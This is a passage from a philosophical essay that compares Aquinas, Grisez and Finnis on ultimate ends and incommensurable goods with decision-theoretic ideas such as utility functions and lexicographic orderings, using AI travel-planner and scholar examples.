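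Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar view from Aristotle's account of artefacts. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Its purpose comes from the people who make it and sleep in it. Fourie argues that the purposes of advanced AI systems likewise come from design, training and deployment. Such a system has a weaker unity than a living thing, because only an outside activity organizes its parts. It may also have several ends at once, and these can conflict. Its developers train it for one purpose, a company deploys it for another, and a user may want something else.

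Fourie can still explain why such a system might acquire resources. Aristotle called a thing hypothetically necessary if it must be present for some end to be achieved, as bricks and beams must be for a house. If developers train an AI to plan far ahead and a company then uses it where resources are scarce, acquiring more of them may become hypothetically necessary, though nobody asked for it. This explanation doesn't require the AI to have coherent preferences or a single end. It also suggests a remedy, which is to have the AI plan over a shorter period so that it needs fewer resources. But the AI differs from the house in one respect, because an AI that works out what its task requires and gets it is also doing part of the builder's job.

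Two Thomist writers class AI with the arrow, and not only because it is an artefact. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, describes its goal-directedness as "teleonomy", the biologist Ernst Mayr's term for behaviour directed by a program, and contrasts this with the intrinsic tendencies of natural things. But Mayr applied the idea to living things, whose program is genetic, so having a program can't be what separates a machine from an animal. Tabaczek's better reason is that an AI is a collection of parts with only an accidental unity. He grants that new dispositions in such systems might count as a rudimentary form of Aristotelian teleology, but holds that they would still depend on purposes introduced by engineers.

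In *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024), Xu considers a proposed AI adviser that would question people about their moral decisions, for instance by asking whether they had noticed a contradiction. Xu argues that it could not be virtuous as humans are, because it lacks a mind or soul to have the virtues and cannot be directed to God as its ultimate end. Its designers delegate its purposes to it through detailed instructions. This describes the adviser well, but it fits less well where designers state a goal and leave the system to work out how to reach it. Xu also reports the opposing view of John Sullins, who counts a robot as a moral agent if it acts without others' direct control, seems to act deliberately, and behaves in a way that implies responsibility to others.

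### An agent that plans for itself

Suppose Fifi's only instruction to the travel program is to get her to Rome by Saturday. The flights are full, so it checks a train, finds that she would miss her connection, and books her on an earlier train. It chose the earlier train so that she would make the connection, and the connection so that she would reach Rome. By Aquinas's test, the program directs itself, unlike an arrow, because it orders things toward an end.

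Fifi supplied the end, but an agent can pursue an end rationally without having originated it. Aquinas says that a man who acts at someone else's command need not know what the command is for. A messenger with a sealed letter, for example, may not know the purpose of his errand. But if his master tells him the purpose and leaves the route to him, he has to arrange the means himself, and he is still a rational agent even though the errand was his master's idea. Human beings don't choose to want fulfilment either, so if rational agents had to originate their own ends, people wouldn't qualify.

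A Thomist can answer that the program only behaves as though it understood what an end is. For Aquinas, the object of the will is the good in general. The messenger can ask whether his errand is worth running and refuse to go if he learns that the letter would ruin an innocent man. A program that could only search for routes could not weigh its goal against anything else. This is a good reason to deny that it has a will, but it would be harder to deny one to a program that weighed its instructions against other considerations. To exclude every possible program, Tabaczek relies on the view that intellect and will belong to an immaterial human soul, which could not develop from matter alone. Xu argues instead that mathematical models and algorithms cannot capture the human mind. Readers who reject both views will probably see a series of intermediate cases between the arrow and the messenger.

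Even if some AI directs itself to ends, only part of Aquinas's argument applies to it. His argument that a series of ends must stop applies to any planner, because a program that pursued each thing only for the sake of another would have nothing to plan for. But his main argument for a *single* ultimate end begins from the premise that everything seeks its own perfection. Getting Fifi to Rome improves her weekend, but it is not clear that it perfects the program. Aquinas also argues that nature tends to one thing, but on Fourie's account an AI has no such nature. Its chains of reasons could therefore stop at as many different ends as its makers and users have given it.

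*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, because evolution gave them many separate values that require compromises and sometimes random choices. It adds that the texts used to train AI express a similar diversity of goals, and doubts that an intelligent AI would be an optimizer with one overriding aim. The coherence argument is compatible with all of this diversity. It still gives the AI a reason to make its compromises consistent, because it assumes nothing about the agent's nature and applies as readily to a company board as to a person. But an AI that made its compromises fully consistent would still have all its different ends, with a settled rate of exchange between them.

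## Whether goods need a common scale, and whether desire can be satisfied

A settled rate of exchange between different ends puts them on one scale. An agent with a single utility function always has such a scale, whatever kinds of goods it is choosing between. Grisez and Finnis hold that reason has no common measure for the basic human goods, and that people could not choose freely if it had one.

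### Two claims about basic goods

In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987), Grisez, Boyle and Finnis make two claims, which they admit to having sometimes confused. The first is about kinds of basic good, such as health, knowledge and friendship. We could measure two of them against each other only if they were the same sort of thing or got their goodness from something more basic. In the first case they would not be two kinds of good, and in the second they would not be basic. The three conclude that no basic good, considered simply as such, is better than another.

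This shows at most that basic goods have no common unit. The philosopher Robert Koons, who is broadly a Thomist, points out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that we can often rank things without being able to say how much better one is than another. He thinks a rational person sees at once that saving a child's life matters more than a trivial game, without having to find some ingredient that both contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) similarly distinguishes incommensurable values, which have no common measure, from incomparable options, neither of which is at least as good as the other.

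A utility function does not require a common ingredient either. The person choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff got her numbers from the odds she would accept, and the cities did not need to contain different amounts of any one thing. So the first claim does not rule out a utility function. To rule one out, Grisez and his co-authors would have to show that a person can lack a settled preference between her options.

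Their second claim comes closer to this, because it is about particular options. Someone may have the same reasons for a holiday at the beach as for one in the mountains, but each place offers something the other lacks. In *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, Grisez says that free choice depends only on this second claim. If one option offers everything the others do and more, a person loses interest in the others and takes it without having to choose. In his earlier *Critique of the Proportionalist Method of Moral Judgment*, he says that free choice is neither needed nor present when a person has found one option clearly best. Baur attributes to Boyle the similar view that a choice is free only if the options are incommensurable in their goodness. On this view, an agent that had already ranked all its options would have no free choices to make, except perhaps between tied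 options.

But an option can be better overall without offering everything the other does. A man who leaves his coffee to rescue someone loses the coffee, and hardly anyone would doubt that the rescue is better. George (1992) replies to a critic who argues that, if basic values are incommensurable, the man ordinarily has no conclusive moral reason to get up. Grisez could answer that a moral norm such as the Golden Rule requires him to get up, without anyone measuring a life against a drink. In a passage that Koons quotes, Finnis accepts that people have to know which burdens they would find too great in order to apply the Golden Rule. He thinks they know this from their feelings, because they cannot learn it by reason. Koons objects that feelings may not settle the matter, since one option may attract a person most now, while another promises more pleasure and a third less regret.

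### Why limited goods do not compel the will

Aquinas explains free choice without claiming that goods are incommensurable. In Question 10 of the second part of the *Summa*, *The manner in which the will is moved*, he compares willing to seeing. Someone who looks at a thing that is coloured all over can't help seeing it, but if only part of it is coloured, she can look at the other part and not see it. Similarly, a perfect good lacks nothing, so a person cannot reject it if she wills anything at all. Every other good lacks something, and she can turn it down by thinking about what it lacks. She need not will even happiness at a given moment, because she can think about something else.

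In Article 6 of Question 13, *Whether man chooses of necessity or freely*, Aquinas considers the objection that people must always choose the best option. In the objection's example, a hungry man has two portions of food, equally appetizing and equally near, and nothing moves him toward one more than the other. If he cannot choose something that is only as good as the alternative, he certainly cannot choose something worse. Aquinas replies that when two things are equal in one respect, we can still notice another respect in which one is better. For example, the hungry man might notice that one portion is still warm.

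The reply deals only with ties, but Aquinas's main answer also covers unequal options. Even the best available option lacks something, and a worse one has some attraction of its own. Koons therefore suggests that Aquinas locates freedom in how a person considers her options. She could have chosen the other option because she could have thought about the two in a way that made it look better. *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will* likewise holds that freedom, for Aquinas, is the working of intellect and will, without any third power.

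People can have this freedom even when the goods share a measure. A ten-pound note is worth exactly twice as much as a five-pound note, yet someone may decline the larger gift because it would leave him too indebted to the giver. In 1976, Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen cited Aquinas as holding that the goods people choose between are incommensurable because each is limited. But two limited goods can still be easy to measure against each other, as the banknotes are.

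A decision theorist might find it hard to tell the hungry man from an agent with a preferential gap. Making the cold loaf slightly bigger might not settle his choice, since he could still think about the warmth of the other. But an agent with a gap has no preference between the loaves, whereas Aquinas's hungry man comes to prefer one through how he thinks about them.

### Whether choosing reveals a trade-off

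An economist could object that people measure such goods against each other whenever they choose between them. Suppose a scholar will give up two hours of writing to visit a sick friend, but will not give up six. Her choices imply that she values the visit at between two and six hours of writing, even if she insists that friendship and knowledge have no common measure. Robert, the hospital administrator, put an implicit price on a life in the same way.

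Boyle and his co-authors partly agree. They say that when a person chooses, she experiences herself "making commensurable what was not commensurable". On their account, the scholar's rate of exchange is real once she has chosen, and it lasts until she changes it. But she could not have used it to make the choice, because it did not exist beforehand.

Koons draws a related distinction between representing choices and explaining why they are rational. Numbers may fit everything the scholar does, but it doesn't follow that her choices are rational because they maximize those numbers. He thinks coherence arguments show at most that she needs to adopt *some* permissible weighting of her goods. Grisez and Finnis already allow personal weightings, so he thinks these arguments don't count against their view.

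A weighting is useful even if nothing made it the right one to begin with. Suppose the scholar gives up four hours of writing on Monday for a visit, and on Tuesday refuses to give up one hour for an equally good visit. If she had stayed at home on Monday and gone on Tuesday, she would have seen her friend just as much and had three more hours to write, so she has lost something for nothing, like Alice with her apples. This loss offers part of an answer to Koons's objection to Finnis's appeal to personal commitments. Koons argues that a commitment cannot settle what a person should do next if she can cancel it whenever she likes. The loss of three hours gives the scholar a reason not to keep changing her weighting, although it gives her no reason to start with one weighting rather than another.

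### Two masters

In Article 5 of *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas quotes the saying from Matthew's gospel that no one can serve two masters, and adds that it means two masters "that are not ordered toward one another". If one master sends a servant to market and the other tells him to stay at home, he cannot obey both, but he knows what to do if one master's orders always come first. So the saying, as Aquinas explains it, rules out having several final ends with no order among them but allows ranked ends. A lexicographic ordering ranks them by letting a lower objective decide only between options that tie on the higher one.

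For Aquinas, however, a lower end usually serves the higher one and does not merely rank below it, just as a steward gives orders so that his lord's plans will succeed. In a lexicographic ordering, the lower objective need not serve the higher one. An AI that puts obeying shutdown instructions above its other tasks does not do those tasks for the sake of obeying. Aquinas's argument from the perfect good is also stricter than the saying about masters. If the AI would still want to do its tasks well after obeying perfectly, then obedience was not its complete good. A lexicographic agent can therefore have well-ordered ends and still lack a single ultimate end in Aquinas's sense.

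Thomists and defenders of incommensurability disagree about where order among human goods comes from. *Ethics Without God* takes the Thomist position that God is the source of a hierarchy of goods and so gives choice its ultimate direction. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez accepts that goods form hierarchies in several senses but says that none of these provides a common denominator.

In 2001 he added that a person can still organize her whole life around one good, but that only harmony with God could be that good. Many of her choices have nothing to do with knowledge, and not every choice affects her harmony with other people. He also thinks that an upright person will give up any amount of knowledge, and even her life, rather than act against her conscience. This priority is strict, but it leaves her plenty to decide because many options are compatible with a good conscience.

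### A treatise or a sick friend

Suppose the scholar has one free day. She can finish her treatise, which will otherwise come out a year late, or she can visit her sick friend. In the first version of the case, her friend is only mildly ill and has other visitors. The second is the same, except that the hospital café is giving visitors a free lunch. In the third, her friend is dying and has nobody else.

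Suppose the utility function assigns 0.70 to finishing the treatise, 0.69 to an ordinary visit, and 0.95 to a visit to a dying friend. The lunch adds 0.02. The lexicographic ordering puts knowledge first and friendship second.

| What guides her choice | Friend mildly ill | With a free lunch | Friend dying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant end | Whichever brings her closer to God | The same | Visit |
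| Inclusive end | Either | Either | Visit |
| One utility function | Treatise | Visit | Visit |
| Lexicographic ordering | Treatise | Treatise | Treatise |
| Incomplete preferences | Either | Either | Visit, if she prefers it |

On the dominant reading, the treatise and the visit both attract the scholar as limited shares of God's goodness, so she has one standard for comparing them, though it may be hard to apply. Aquinas ranks contemplation first in this life, which favours the treatise, but he also thinks that love of God leads people to love their neighbours. The free lunch makes no difference unless it affects her relation to God. If her friend is dying alone, it is hard to see how staying at her desk could bring her closer to God.

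On the inclusive reading, knowledge and friendship are both parts of her end, and Finnis does not expect one correct way of combining them. In the first two versions, she may do either. In the third, staying at home would be unreasonable, because it would treat friendship as worth nothing when her friend most needed her.

Among the guides in the table, the lunch changes only the utility function's answer, because the visit was only 0.01 behind. The utility function also gives a definite answer unless options tie. But that answer depends on numbers that decision theory does not supply. A scholar with perfectly coherent preferences could value finishing the treatise at 0.99, and she would then go on writing while her friend died.

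The lexicographic scholar never leaves her desk while another hour would improve the treatise. If she put friendship first, she would visit in all three versions, and again on every later day when a visit would do her friend any good. The dominant end also puts one thing above everything else, but it has neither effect, because a treatise and a visit can both serve God, whereas visiting a friend does nothing to finish the treatise.

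Incomplete preferences permit the same choices as the inclusive end in the first two versions, but they offer less guidance in the third. Decision theory allows the scholar to have a gap between finishing her treatise and comforting a dying friend, whereas the inclusive end gives her a reason to go to her friend. Thornley's policy for agents with gaps can still guide her once she has set out. If she has given up the chance to finish the treatise and is halfway to the hospital, she should not turn back to work on it.

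### A ceiling on utility

Aquinas's ultimate end leaves nothing to desire, and a utility function can have a highest value too. Suppose a travel program's utility is 1 if Fifi is in Rome on Saturday and 0 if she isn't. By the program's standard, no outcome could be better than her being there. But until Saturday it has only a chance *p* of success:

EU = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

If the program's present plan has a 99 per cent chance of working, reserving a seat on a second flight might raise the chance to 99.9 per cent. Its expected utility would rise from 0.99 to 0.999. A third reservation might bring the chance to 99.99 per cent and add another 0.0009. The gains get smaller, but a program with no other goal has no reason to decline any of them. If its goals also included saving Fifi money, it would stop when the next reservation cost more than it was worth. So a ceiling on how good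 an outcome can be doesn't limit how much an agent will do to make the best outcome more likely.

If its information could be wrong, the program might keep checking that Fifi is really in Rome even after she lands. Its designers could instead tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. It would then have no reason to reserve more seats, but only because it would no longer be maximizing expected utility.

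A believer who could still lose her end through a mortal sin is in a similar position, since she always has some reason to guard against such a sin. Aquinas thinks this changes when a person sees God. In Question 82 of the First Part, *Of The Will*, he says that the will of someone who sees God's essence holds to God by necessity, just as everyone now necessarily wants to be happy. Wang's account of Aquinas lists the fear of loss among the things that spoil happiness in this life, so perfect happiness would have to exclude that fear too.

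Uncertainty therefore does not distinguish the perfect good from a maximum. If the travel program could be certain that Fifi was in Rome, it too would have nothing more to gain.

### Possessing a good and reaching a maximum

The outcome at the top of a utility scale is only the best of those listed, and the agent may still dislike it, as with the holiday in Cardiff. Aquinas measures the perfect good by what the will is capable of wanting. In Question 82 he says that this capacity extends to the universal and perfect good, so no individual good can compel the will. We could imitate this by giving the highest utility only to outcomes that leave the agent with nothing more to want. Reaching the maximum would then mean that the agent's desires were satisfied, not just that every alternative was worse.

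Even so, an agent's utility can be at its highest even if the agent possesses nothing. If the scholar cares above all that people read her treatise after her death, the best outcome on her scale can come about only when she is no longer there to know of it. Beatitude can't come about in this way, because human beings attain it by knowing and loving God, which requires them to exist and to be aware of it.

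This is a difference in kind, but a utility function can take account of it. An agent could assign its highest utility only to outcomes in which it knows and loves the perfect good. The function would then correctly rank nothing above beatitude. The agent would still be satisfied by knowing and loving that good, not by the utility assigned to it.

Feeling satisfied is not enough for happiness either. Finnis mentions a thought experiment about a brain plugged into a machine that supplies whatever experiences it would enjoy. He says people reject this life as unworthy of a person, even though it would be wholly "satisfying". An agent whose utility depended only on its own feelings could maximize its utility inside the machine. On Aquinas's view, it would not be happy, because it would feel that it possessed a good without possessing one.

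Another question is what an agent does once it has everything it wants. Grisez and colleagues imagine a state of perfect happiness in which a person has no reason to do anything except what contributes to that state or forms part of it. If the travel program were certain of success, it would be indifferent among all the actions that kept Fifi in Rome. In 2001 Grisez raised a similar problem for Aquinas, arguing that if people who see God have nothing else to desire, they have no reason to do anything else and could not even talk to one another. Aquinas can answer that seeing God is itself an activity, so their rest is not idleness, but this does not explain why they would also want to talk.

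Grisez holds that human desire never ends. Everyone has more desires than he can satisfy, so he has to choose, for example, between marrying and a way of life that excludes marriage. Grisez denies that this makes desire pointless, because desire leads people to whatever fulfilment they achieve. His view doesn't require happiness to grow without bound. Suppose a person's utility after *n* years in the kingdom of God is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It is 1/2 after one year, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. It keeps rising but never reaches 1, so she has more to enjoy every year and never has everything.
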